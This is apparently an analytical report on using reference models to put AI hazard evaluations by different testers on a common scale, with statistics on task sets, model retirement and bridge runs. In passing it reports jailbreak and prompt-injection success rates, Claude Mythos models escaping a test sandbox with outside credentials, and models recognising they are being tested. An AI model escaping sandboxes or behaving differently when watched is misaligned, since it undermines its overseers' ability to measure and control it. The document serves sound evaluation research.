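Ghosh and colleagues expect the reference to improve as small open models become safer, which would raise the standard. Suppose a chatbot gives violating answers 1.2% of the time and the reference rate is 1.0%. The chatbot's ratio is 1.2 and its grade is Good. If a newer pair of open models lowers the reference rate to 0.6%, the ratio rises to 2.0 and the grade drops to Fair, although the chatbot hasn't changed.

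This is reasonable for someone choosing a chatbot today. MLCommons explains Good as a competitive level of safety given the present state of the art, which changes over time. But grades from two different years can't be compared unless the reference's score is public for both. The chatbot's own 1.2% stays the same if the prompts and the panel do. Publishing that figure beside the grade would let readers separate a change in the chatbot from a change in the reference.

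MLCommons requires anyone who publishes a result to name the benchmark version and to label results from withdrawn versions as obsolete and unfit for safety decisions. A developer that changes the system's weights, system prompt or safety features may not keep advertising the old grade.

The effect is the reverse of the ratcheting that STREAM warns about, because ever safer comparison models make an unchanged system look worse.

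The grading method has changed little since its release. TechBullion's *MLCommons Enhances AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* reports that version 1.1 added French in February 2025. In mid-2026, MLCommons still described the safety benchmark as version 1.0, with the same grade limits. By then, 109 models had been tested across the AILuminate family of benchmarks, according to MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*.

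A draft benchmark for jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, keeps the grading logic but also measures how far each system's safety falls under attack, using the system itself as the baseline. This matters because version 1.0 doesn't include expert attackers who adapt to their target. Ghosh and colleagues report a preliminary study in which the testing company PRISM Eval raised the success rate of its prompts from 8% to 78% in fewer than five rounds of automatic improvement. Techniques that worked on one system often worked less well on others, so two systems with the same grade could differ widely in how well they withstand a determined attacker.

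### The US and UK joint tests of 2024

In 2024, the US and UK governments' AI safety institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. The UK institute is now the AI Security Institute. The US institute became CAISI and was recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

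US AISI and UK AISI (2024) compared o1 with four reference models: the original and upgraded versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1-preview and GPT-4o. They identified each by its release date and exact API name so that another tester could request the same version. They had tested the upgraded Sonnet in their previous report.

The US institute ran all five models on Cybench, the set of 40 capture-the-flag exercises, with ten attempts at each. o1 solved 45% of the tasks at least once, and the best reference solved 35%. Each figure has a standard error of about 8 points, which would make the 10-point gap weak evidence of a difference if the scores were independent. Because the models attempted the same tasks, they can also be compared task by task. o1 solved every task that any reference solved, plus four that the upgraded Sonnet did not. If the two models were equally likely to solve each task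 that only one of them solved, the same model would solve all four one time in eight, so even this comparison is weak evidence that o1 was better.

The UK institute used 47 different cyber tasks, 32 of them private, and found the opposite. On tasks that a technical person without security training should manage, o1 solved 79% and the upgraded Sonnet 90%, again with ten attempts. At the next difficulty level, the best reference model scored 46%. The technical report gives o1's score at that level as 46% in one place and 36% in another. The public summary, US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, uses 36%.

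Of the existing tests, this one comes closest to the situation of developers A and B, because two testers ran the same models on different tasks. In log-odds, o1 was 0.42 ahead of the upgraded Sonnet on the US tasks and 0.87 behind it on the UK's easier group. The institutes warn that smaller differences may fall within the margin of error, so chance could explain the reversal. The mix of tasks could also explain it, since the three tasks that only o1 solved on Cybench were all about cryptography. A reader who saw only one of the two results would have misjudged how well that result generalised.

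The institutes say that their comparison "cannot provide a reliable comparison of capabilities". One reason is that a harness may suit some models better than others. In the Claude report, US AISI and UK AISI say they optimised their agents particularly for the two Sonnet models. They considered this cautious because it made them less likely to miss a dangerous lead over the reference models, but it could also produce arbitrary differences. The early version of o1 had trouble calling tools and formatting its answers, so the institutes adapted their agents to help it.

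They also gave every model the same number of attempts and messages, without adjusting for what each model cost to run. Their error bars don't cover the effect of a different agent design. They called the findings preliminary because they had only a short period of access.

The biology results for Claude show how much a relative result can depend on whether the model has tools. On multiple-choice questions about practical research, the upgraded Sonnet without tools did significantly worse than human experts in every category but one. With tools, it overtook both the experts and the reference models on the questions about DNA and protein sequences.

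### CAISI's evaluations of DeepSeek

CAISI has since used reference models to compare Chinese models with US ones. In September 2025, it tested three DeepSeek models against four US models: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarises the results on 19 benchmarks. The gap was largest in cyber and software engineering, where the best US model solved over 20% more tasks than DeepSeek V3.1, the strongest of the three.

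DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests that used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the US reference models. Agents built on it were also 12 times as likely as US frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task.

The same announcement quotes the US Commerce Secretary saying that "American AI dominates". A tester whose government has a stake in the outcome might be tempted to choose tasks or reference models that make its own country's AI look better. In a later evaluation, CAISI guarded against part of this risk by committing to its overall set of benchmarks in advance.

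CAISI (2026) compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini and Opus 4.6 on nine benchmarks in five domains: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI controlled token budgets and agent software across the benchmarks. It also reproduced DeepSeek's published score on one public benchmark, GPQA-Diamond, to rule out errors in its setup of the model. Developers could run the same kind of check on a reference model before using it on their private tasks.

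CAISI combined the results with the equation from the previous section in its simplest form, in which every task has the same slope. It estimated the difficulty of each individual task and the ability of each model, giving the five domains equal weight. On its scale, 200 points correspond to a threefold increase in the odds of solving a task:

| Model | Ability (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1260 ± 28 |
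| Opus 4.6 | 999 ± 27 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 800 ± 28 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 749 ± 46 |

Opus 4.6 is 199 points above V4. On a task that V4 has a 50% chance of solving, Opus 4.6 should have a 75% chance and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

CAISI also put V4 eight months behind the frontier, because it performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. That estimate drew on a larger fit of 35 models and 16 benchmarks. A lag in months is easy to understand, but it depends on both the tested model and how fast the leading models improve.

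DeepSeek's technical report instead showed V4 to be about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only two months old, on benchmarks that DeepSeek had chosen. The six-month difference between the two estimates of V4's lag is far larger than the sampling error. GPT-5.5 is 460 points above V4, and if GPT-5 was at V4's level, the frontier had gained nearly 60 points a month, so an error of 28 points equals about half a month.

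V4's position relative to Opus 4.6 varies widely across CAISI's results. V4 is well behind on the cyber benchmark (32% against 46%), on PortBench, a private set of programming tasks (44% against 60%), and on the abstract reasoning test ARC-AGI-2 (46% against 63%). DeepSeek's report included none of these. But V4 is slightly ahead on all three mathematics benchmarks and on one of the two science benchmarks. CAISI's full set of benchmarks was not selective, but its chart of the disagreement compares DeepSeek's selection with only the CAISI benchmarks on which V4 trails.

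The overall lag is less informative about hazards than it looks, because cyber makes up only a fifth of the score and none of the benchmarks concerns weapons. CAISI also estimated V4's 32% on the cyber benchmark from a subset of runs. Its later assessment of GLM-5.2 is more useful for judging hazards because it reports cyber ability separately. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's cyber ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6 and lower than that of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Z.ai had published no cyber results of its own.

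### From one tester to many

CAISI runs every model on the same tasks under its own rules, so it can compare two models task by task. The reference models mainly help readers interpret the new score. MLCommons does the same with its official prompts. In a similar test reported by FedScoop, Scale AI worked with CAISI to build 600 chemistry questions with possible harmful uses and ran about 30 frontier models on them.

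The proposal has many testers and many task sets, so the references would have to connect tasks that no single tester has seen together.

We can roughly estimate how well this might work by treating CAISI's two software benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and PortBench, as if they belonged to different developers, with GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.5 as the reference models.

| | SWE-bench Verified | PortBench |
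|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini (first reference) | 73% | 41% |
| GPT-5.5 (second reference) | 81% | 78% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74% | 44% |
| Opus 4.6 | 79% | 60% |
| V4's distance below GPT-5.5 in log-odds | 0.40 | 1.51 |
| V4's position, with the references at 0 and 1 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Opus 4.6's position on the same scale | 0.73 | 0.47 |

With GPT-5.5 as the only reference, the two developers would disagree sharply about V4, because PortBench separates the models much more than SWE-bench Verified does. With both references, they would agree almost exactly. Opus 4.6 fits less well because it is most of the way to GPT-5.5 on one benchmark and only about halfway on the other. This difference of 0.25 is close to the earlier one for the invented R3.

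This comparison covers only one pair of benchmarks, and a single tester ran both, so elicitation was more consistent than it would be across two companies. The positions on SWE-bench Verified are also imprecise because the references are only 8 points apart there. Even with 500 tasks, the standard error of each position is about 0.3 without pairing, so chance could explain both the agreement on V4 and the disagreement on Opus 4.6.

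## Choosing the reference models

Developers need reference models that differ clearly in ability, as the imprecise positions on SWE-bench Verified show. But no reference model should solve almost all or almost none of the tasks in a set.

### Scores near 0% and 100%

Suppose a reference model tries each of 100 tasks once. If it solves 50, its log-odds have a standard error of 0.20. If it solves 2 or 98, the standard error is 0.71, and the developer would need about 1,280 tasks to reduce it to 0.20.

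If the reference model solves none of the tasks, its log-odds are undefined, and so is every distance from it. A common fix is to add half a success and half a failure, which gives log-odds of −5.3 for 100 tasks. Adding one of each gives −4.6, so the distance depends on an arbitrary convention. The developer can still state a minimum distance. A model that solves none of 100 tasks probably has a true success rate below 3%, so a tested model that scores 40% is probably at least 3.1 above it in log-odds. The true distance could be much larger.

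One reference model therefore can't serve both easy and hard task sets. In data from Epoch AI, GPT-5 mini at its medium reasoning setting scores 78% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, and 19% on the research-level problems of FrontierMath. Those scores differ by 2.7 in log-odds. On a third set, harder than FrontierMath by the same amount, GPT-5 mini would score about 1.5%.

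With two reference models, the distance between their scores also matters, because the 0-to-1 scale divides by it. The table shows how precisely 100 tasks measure that distance when the two scores are equally far from 50%. It ignores the gain in precision from pairing.

| Scores of the two references | Distance in log-odds | Standard error | Error as a share of the distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% and 60% | 0.81 | 0.29 | 36% |
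| 30% and 70% | 1.69 | 0.31 | 18% |
| 20% and 80% | 2.77 | 0.35 | 13% |
| 10% and 90% | 4.39 | 0.47 | 11% |
| 2% and 98% | 7.78 | 1.01 | 13% |

Scores of roughly 20% and 80% are a sensible target for the two reference models. The relative error is almost two-thirds lower than with scores of 40% and 60%. A wider spread gains little and is risky, because a pair that scores 10% and 90% on one developer's tasks could easily score 1% and 50% on another's. Grading mistakes also distort log-odds most when scores are near 0% or 100%.

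### The anchor-choice study

The best evidence on choosing a reference model comes from a different kind of test, in which an AI judge compares two models' answers to the same prompt. Comparing every pair of models is expensive, so popular benchmarks compare each model with a single "anchor". *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, IBM Research and MIT, examines how much the choice of anchor matters.

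The researchers had five AI judges each compare every pair of 22 models on each of the 750 prompts in Arena-Hard-v2.0, which are difficult user questions and creative writing requests. This produced 866,250 judgments. They then used each model in turn as the only anchor, ranked the other models by how often they beat it, and compared this ranking with the one from all pairs.

With DeepSeek-V3 as judge, the best anchor was Gemma 3 27B, a mid-ranking model. The ranking it produced had a correlation of 0.957 with the full ranking, which means that 5 of the 231 pairs of models were in the opposite order. The worst anchor was o3, the strongest model in the pool, with 21 pairs reversed. The weakest models also made poor anchors.

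The researchers also compared the rankings with human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two models' answers. Replacing the worst anchor with the best raised the correlation with the human ranking by 0.18 to 0.31, depending on the judge. When all pairs of models were compared, replacing the worst judge with the best raised it by 0.18.

Strong models make poor anchors because they win too often. On about 500 of Arena-Hard's 750 prompts, o3 beat every other model, so those prompts gave no information about how the others compare. Don-Yehiya and colleagues call a prompt informative for two models if they get different verdicts against the anchor. On average, 45% of prompts were informative with o3 as the anchor, compared with 61% with o3 Mini, the highest share of any anchor. Detecting that one model is better when it wins 55% of the informative prompts would take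 about 1,010 prompts in total with o3 Mini and 1,370 with o3, both more than Arena-Hard has.

Using several anchors helped, but less than avoiding a bad one. A single anchor picked at random had an average correlation of 0.92 with the full ranking, compared with 0.82 for o3.

Only part of this applies to hazard tasks. The anchor affects every verdict in pairwise judging, but in a pass-or-fail test, whether a model breaks into the network doesn't depend on how the reference did. All of the tested model's results therefore remain informative even when the reference is strong. The reference adds error only through its own score, and that error grows slowly at first as the score rises above 50%. The standard error is 0.20 for a reference at 50% and 0.25 for one at 80%.

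For a hazard test, a "middling" reference should score near the middle of the task set's range, rather than rank in the middle of a pool of models. On a very hard cyber range, the strongest model available may be the only one that scores near 50%, which would make it the best reference. The study also ranked models on one shared set of prompts, so it provides no direct evidence on how well a reference links two different sets.

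The researchers' advice to run a small pilot does apply here. With only ten prompts, they could reliably identify the least informative anchors. On pass-or-fail tasks, a model with a true success rate of 2% would solve at most one of ten tasks 98% of the time, while a model with a rate of 50% would do so only 1% of the time. Every developer could try the candidates on ten of its own tasks before the group agrees on a list. If each developer chose its own references after seeing the results, it could pick the ones that made its own model look better.

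### Family effects

References also need to come from different developers, because models from one developer tend to share strengths and weaknesses. General ability still explains much of how models score, and a model that ranks high on one benchmark usually ranks high on others. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories.

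Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis to look for these shared patterns. This method finds the weighted sums of benchmark scores that account for most of the variation between models. The first component explains about half of the variation and gives every benchmark a positive weight, so it works as a measure of general capability. The second gives positive weight to benchmarks that require a model to act as an agent, such as by operating a computer, and negative weight to benchmarks of video understanding and very hard mathematics. The five models that score highest on it are all Claude models, and the five that score lowest are all from OpenAI.

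This second component was only borderline significant when compared with random data, and the analysis filled in many missing scores. The models at its two ends date from 2024 and 2025, so newer families may differ. Still, the pattern is relevant to hazard tests because many cyber tasks require agents.

The invented scores for developers A and B show how large the effect could be. On the scale from R1 to R2, A's model was at 0.64 and B's at 0.82. Suppose that R1 and R2 come from one family and that A's tasks happen to suit this family, raising its log-odds of success by 0.3. Without that advantage, R1 would have scored 24% instead of 30%, and R2 69% instead of 75%. A's model would then be at 0.80, so the choice of family would account for nearly the whole gap between the two tested models.

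A third reference from the same family wouldn't reveal the problem, because it would have the same advantage of 0.3 and its position between R1 and R2 wouldn't change. If A's model also belonged to the family, the advantage would cancel for A but not for its competitors. Using only Claude models as references would therefore treat Anthropic's new models differently from other developers' models.

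Even models from different companies may not be independent. Anthropic has complained of illicit distillation, in which another developer trains its model on Claude's outputs, and such a model might inherit some of Claude's profile.

People are an extreme example of a different family. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab placed groups of people on Epoch AI's scale as if they were models. When it used all 38 benchmarks, average people scored as more capable than experts in their own fields. Most of the average group's scores came from common-sense tests, which are easy for people but have historically been hard for AI. The lab had to remove eight benchmarks to put the groups in a sensible order. Human scores help readers interpret a hazard result, but they are a poor way to link two task sets.

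### Capability and behaviour

A model that is a good reference for capabilities may be a bad reference for behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable is available to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos.

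Fable's safeguards block penetration testing, exploit writing and most biology research, as Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports. Older models answer the blocked requests, Opus 4.8 for cyber and Opus 5 for biology. A developer that used Fable as a capability reference would therefore measure a mixture of Fable, its safeguards and an older model.

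The earlier Fable 5 already caused this problem on ordinary benchmarks. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, recorded a refusal or a switch to an older model on 9% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, evaluators had to choose between a "pure" score that excluded the older model's influence and a "practical" score that included refusals and switches.

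Hazard tasks would trigger far more blocks. If a reference model could solve half the tasks but its safeguards blocked half of all tasks at random, it would score 25%. A tested model run without safeguards would then appear 1.10 further ahead of the reference in log-odds than it is. Developers need the version of the reference without safeguards to compare capability, and the version the public uses to compare how often models refuse.

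Within one family, a more capable model can misbehave less often. Anthropic ran its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosed test environment, and most of the scenarios could be solved only by escaping it. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, Help Net Security reports. Mythos 5.2 is the strongest of the three at cyber tasks, but it is a weak reference for this behaviour because it would misbehave only about three times in a 100-scenario test. Its standard error would be 0.58, compared with about 0.20 for the older Mythos 5.

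A behavioural reference may also recognise that it is being tested. Compared with other recent Claude models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 more often said they suspected a test. If one developer's scenarios look more artificial than another's, the same reference may behave better on them simply because it recognises the test. This effect would look like a difference between the task sets, and it might affect the tested model to a different degree.

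### How quickly a reference falls out of range

A fixed model keeps its score on a fixed task set. It falls out of range because developers switch to harder tasks once new models have mastered the old ones. Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI.

Since September 2024, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI's analysis of data from 1 September 2026. When the index launched, a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling in the length of task a model can complete, as METR measures it. If that still holds, frontier models can complete tasks about seven times as long as frontier models could a year earlier.

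Suppose developers always choose tasks on which the newest frontier model scores 50%, and stop using a reference model once it scores below 10%. How long a reference model stays in use then depends on the slope of the task set. The estimates below use the slopes of the two public benchmarks from the earlier section.

| Reference when adopted | Steep task set (like ARC-AGI) | Shallow task set (like WeirdML) |
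|---|---|---|
| At the frontier | 9 months | 23 months |
| 8 index points behind | 2 months | 16 months |

The index measures general capability, but progress on a particular hazard can be faster or slower. For example, Epoch AI found that Claude Mythos Preview was a major advance in exploit development, so a reference model could drop out of range sooner on such tasks.

Always using the best available model as the reference would avoid the floor, but the reference would keep changing. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 was the best model for about a year from March 2023, and the next-longest lead, held by o1, lasted just over three months.

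### A worked panel

A panel for late 2026 could consist of four models released between June and August. Two of them, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, are almost equal in general ability but come from Anthropic and OpenAI, the developers at opposite ends of Epoch AI's second component. If these two score very differently on a developer's tasks, it is probably because the tasks suit one family better.

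The table gives each model's index value from Epoch AI and its expected score on three invented task sets with the steeper slope. The calculation uses 168 for the frontier, which is the trend line's value in mid-November. The 90% prediction interval for a new frontier model is 164 to 174.

| Model | Developer | Index value | Easy set (frontier scores 95%) | Medium set (frontier scores 80%) | Hard set (frontier scores 50%) |
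|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | 152.0 | 42% | 13% | 4% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Google DeepMind | 157.1 | 67% | 30% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 161.1 | 82% | 49% | 19% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 161.6 | 84% | 52% | 21% |

The panel works well on the easy and medium sets, where all four models are in range. On the hard set, GLM-5.2 is close to the floor and Gemini 3.7 Flash is at the edge of the range. The distance between Gemini and Opus 5 would be 0.92, with a standard error of 0.42 on 100 tasks, which is too imprecise to base a scale on. Opus 5 would fall below 10% on newly written hard tasks within about four months.

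A developer with mostly hard tasks would need a stronger reference. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra lead Epoch AI's index (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*), but when Epoch AI tried them on real work tasks, neither met the standard it expects of its own employees. A high index value doesn't guarantee a useful score on a particular task set, so a pilot would still be necessary. Developers would also need access to versions of the models without safeguards.

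Each model added to the panel improves precision less than the one before. If the tested model and every reference score near 50% on 100 tasks, the distance from one reference has a standard error of 0.28, compared with 0.22 for the distance from the average of four. No number of references could bring it below 0.20, because the tested model's own error remains. A fourth reference is useful mainly for checking family effects and as a spare when another reference falls out of range.

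### What the panel costs to run

Running four reference models on 100 tasks with ten attempts each takes 4,000 runs. The cost of a run varies widely with the model and the task. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported an average cost per task of $2.34 for Claude Opus 5 and $3.76 for Fable 5.1 on its general index of AI ability, both at maximum effort. In November, Fable 5.2 averaged $26.54 and 45 minutes per task (O'Shei, 2026, *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*). The index probably changed between the two measurements, so the new model may not account for the whole increase. At these prices, 4,000 runs would cost between about $9,400 and $106,000.

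Long agent tasks can cost more. The UK's AI Security Institute has allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt on cyber ranges. An agent rereads its earlier work at every step, and providers charge much less for this repeated input if they have cached it. If an attempt used all 100 million tokens, with 95% cached input, 4% new input and 1% output, it would cost about $114 at Fable 5.1's September prices of $0.25, $10 and $50 per million tokens. At that rate, 4,000 attempts would cost about $455,000. Without caching, each attempt would cost about $1,040. The real bill should be lower because these figures use an expensive model's prices for the whole panel.

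Developers could reduce the number of runs by leaving GLM-5.2 out of the hard set, where it adds almost nothing. They could also make fewer attempts per task if they report average success rates. If half the variance in single-attempt results comes from randomness in the model's answers, going from three attempts per task to ten lowers the standard error by only 9%. For pass@k scores, however, the reference models need as many attempts as the tested model.

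Developers save the most by reusing results. A developer needs to run the references only once on each task set and can then compare several new models against those scores. It has to run the references again if it changes the tasks, the harness or the token budget, and by then a hosted reference may no longer be available.

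## When a hosted reference model is retired or changed

A reference model's old scores can still be useful after the model is retired. If developer A keeps the same tasks, harness, token budget and grading rules, it can fairly compare every model it tests later with R1's 30%. A needs to run R1 again only if it changes one of these. A developer that joins the scheme late would also need to run R1, as would an auditor who wants to repeat the test. If R1 is hosted, its owner decides whether these runs are still possible.

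### How long hosted models last

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, three months for specialised variants and as little as two weeks for previews. It may retire a model sooner for safety or compliance reasons. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* sets a minimum of 60 days' notice for publicly released models. Google's *Gemini deprecations* lists the earliest date on which each model might be retired. Google promises advance notice but sets no minimum period.

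The table shows how long some models have lasted, or will have lasted, on their owners' APIs. Lifetimes start on the release date for Google models and on the date in the snapshot's name for OpenAI and Anthropic models. A snapshot is a dated version of a model that its owner commits to leaving unchanged.

| Model | Start | End of API access | Lifetime | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024 snapshot) | 6 Aug 2024 | 14 Jan 2027 | 29 months | 3 months |
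| o3 | 16 Apr 2025 | 11 Dec 2026 | 20 months | 6 months |
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | 11 Dec 2026 | 16 months | 6 months |
| Claude Opus 3 | 29 Feb 2024 | 5 Jan 2026 | 22 months | 6 months |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 Aug 2025 | 5 Aug 2026 | 12 months | 2 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 Sep 2025 | 30 Nov 2026 | 14 months | 2 months |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5 Feb 2025 | 1 Jun 2026 | 16 months | 3 months |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 18 Nov 2025 | 9 Mar 2026 | 4 months | 11 days |
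| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 13 Aug 2026 | 8 Oct 2026 | 8 weeks | None in the release notes |

OpenAI gave only half the notice for GPT-4o that it promises in its policy for generally available models, and it doesn't explain why in its list. Anthropic also publishes a date before which it will not retire each model. In early 2026, it listed 5 August as that date for Opus 4.1, and it retired the model that day. But Claude Haiku 4.5 was still active a month after its date. Developers planning a panel should probably treat these dates as likely retirement dates.

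Specialised hazard models have the weakest guarantees. OpenAI will shut down a cyber version of GPT-5.5 on 1 February 2027. It gave about three months' notice, but the rules would have allowed two weeks because the model is a preview.

The example panel in the previous section has already lost a model. On 8 October, Google began sending API requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. In March, it had likewise begun sending requests for Gemini 3 Pro Preview to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Requests for a retired Claude model fail, which interrupts a test but can't corrupt it. Rerouting is worse, because a harness that doesn't check which model answered will record the new model's results under the old name. If the replacement is stronger by 0.5 in log-odds, a reference that used to score 50% will score 62%, and every new model will look less dangerous by comparison.

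A provider can also restrict access to a model before retiring it. On 18 September, Google limited the Gemini 2.5 models to people who had actively used them before, but said they were not deprecated. About six weeks later, it deprecated Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash and scheduled rerouting to start on 1 December, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*. In October, existing users could therefore still have run Gemini 2.5 Pro as a reference, but a developer new to it could not.

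A model withdrawn from a chat product may still be available through the API. In mid-November, OpenAI's list of planned API shutdowns included the cyber preview of GPT-5.5 but not GPT-5.5 itself, so developers could keep using GPT-5.5 as a reference whether or not ChatGPT still offered it. Amazon Bedrock and Google's service for Claude models set their own retirement dates, so a Claude model may still be available on those platforms after it has left Anthropic's API.

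### Preserved weights

Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose access to models for comparative studies when those models are retired. In its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), it promises to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of future models with significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. This promise does not give outsiders access to the models. Anthropic says the cost and complexity of keeping models available grow roughly in line with the number it serves, and that it is exploring keeping selected models public.

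*An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that Anthropic has kept this retired model available to all paying users of the Claude app, and to API users who apply. Anthropic intends to grant API requests liberally but makes no similar commitment for other models. However, a model from early 2024, such as Opus 3, would probably solve too few of today's hazard tasks to be a useful reference.

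Because Anthropic has undertaken to preserve model weights, it could reopen a retired reference model to a few approved testers for a week or two each year, at much lower cost than serving it to the public. It would also have to preserve the serving software and settings, which the undertaking doesn't mention. OpenAI may sell some customers dedicated capacity to run a model after its shutdown date, but they have to ask its sales team.

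### What METR could and could not re-run

METR faced this problem when it revised its task suite. METR (2026) added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, partly because some tasks were confusing or easy to game. It also moved to a new harness. It produced new estimates for only 14 of the 33 models that had estimates on the old suite.

METR left out models because they were no longer publicly available, needed major changes to the software that lets them use tools, or had been far from the frontier when they came out. It doesn't say how many of the 19 missing models fall under each reason, so the effect of retirement alone can't be determined from its figures. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 needed the software changes, so METR had to combine their old estimates with new ones for later models to show the trend since 2019.

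METR ran two models, GPT-4-32k-0314 and o1-preview, on the new tasks before the models were withdrawn, though still with the old harness. That could have introduced a small error, since GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better on the original tasks with the old harness than with the new one. On the new tasks, however, each of the three models that METR ran with both harnesses got nearly identical results with either one.

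The models that METR did re-run show why one surviving reference model is not enough. Between the old suite and the new one, METR's estimate of the length of task that a model completes half the time fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes for a November 2023 version of GPT-4, but rose from 138 to 214 minutes for GPT-5. If METR had re-run only GPT-4 and scaled all its old estimates down by the same proportion, its estimate for GPT-5 would have been 58 minutes, just over a quarter of the measured value. Each estimate has a wide margin of error, but METR thinks the new tasks probably have a somewhat different spread of difficulty, which no single conversion factor can correct for.

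Developers can avoid some of these losses by keeping every answer and log. If they later remove a task or correct its grading, they can rescore a retired reference from its saved runs. New tasks need new runs, so it makes sense to run a reference on draft tasks before it is retired.

### Replacing a reference with a bridge run

A bridge run links an old reference model to its successor by testing both on the same tasks while both are available. Suppose the developers want to replace R1 with a newer model, R4:

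1. They agree on R4 after each developer has tried it on a small sample of its own tasks.
2. Each developer runs R1 and R4 on its full task set in the same week, with the same harness, token budget and number of attempts.
3. Each developer compares R1's score with the one it recorded earlier. If the two differ clearly, something has changed, and the developer has to find out what before it goes on.
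4. Each developer calculates the distance between R1 and R4 in log-odds and publishes it with its standard error.
5. Once R1 has gone, each developer measures new models against R4. Adding the distance from step 4 gives their distance from R1.

If R1 scores 30% on A's tasks and R4 scores 50%, R4 is 0.85 logits above R1. A year later, A switches to harder tasks, on which R4 scores 30% and A's new model scores 55%. The new model is 1.05 logits above R4 and therefore 1.90 above R1. It should score about 74% on A's old tasks, although it was never tested on them.

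A needs the bridge only because its tasks or settings changed along with the reference. Otherwise, it could compare the new model directly with R1's recorded 30%. The bridge assumes that the old and new tasks have the same slope. To check this, A needs at least two references that it can run on both task sets, so developers should replace references one at a time.

They also have to choose the successor themselves, because the owners' recommendations change. In June 2026, OpenAI recommended GPT-5.5 as the replacement for GPT-5, according to *Clarification needed*, a thread on its developer forum. By November, it recommended GPT-6.1 Sol. In early 2026, Anthropic suggested Opus 4.6 as the replacement for the retired Claude Sonnet 3.5, and by November it suggested Sonnet 5.5. Two developers that followed the same owner's advice a few months apart would have built bridges to different models.

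The best time for a bridge run is before the owner gives notice, because two months is little time for several companies to agree on a successor, arrange access without safeguards and run thousands of attempts. The service may also get worse. In early 2026, Anthropic's deprecation page warned that deprecated models "are likely to be less reliable than active models", though the November version no longer includes this warning. If failed requests count as failed tasks, R1 will score too low and R4's lead over R1 will look larger than it is.

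### How errors add up

A bridge run has a margin of error. If R1 scores 30% and R4 scores 50% with one attempt at each of 100 tasks, the distance between them has a standard error of 0.30. Reducing that to 0.15 takes about 390 tasks. If the developer compares the models task by task, and R4 solves everything that R1 solves, about 135 tasks are enough.

Each later replacement adds another bridge between the newest reference and R1. Random errors partly cancel, because some bridges overestimate the difference between references and others underestimate it. Four replacements with a standard error of 0.15 each therefore give a combined standard error of 0.30 (0.15 × √4). Biases in the same direction add up, so a bias of 0.05 at each replacement becomes 0.20 after four.

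| Replacements | Combined standard error (0.15 each) | Combined bias (0.05 each) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 9 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 16 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

If each reference model lasts 12 to 16 months, four replacements would take four to five years. By then, a new model predicted to score 50% on the original tasks, based on the chain of bridges, could plausibly score between 36% and 64%. The error in the new model's own test would widen that range.

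Several developers can reduce the random part of the error by putting their bridges on a common scale and averaging them. With five developers whose independent errors are 0.15, averaging would reduce the standard error to 0.07 for one replacement and 0.13 for four. The bias would stay at 0.20 if they all made the same mistake. One likely mistake is to build the harness around newer models, so that it helps each successor slightly more than the model it replaces. New models would then look increasingly dangerous relative to R1.

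A developer that only wants to compare its new model with another company's can ignore the chain and use the current references. The chain matters for noticing slow growth in absolute danger, the "ratcheting" that STREAM warns about.

### Drift behind an unchanged name

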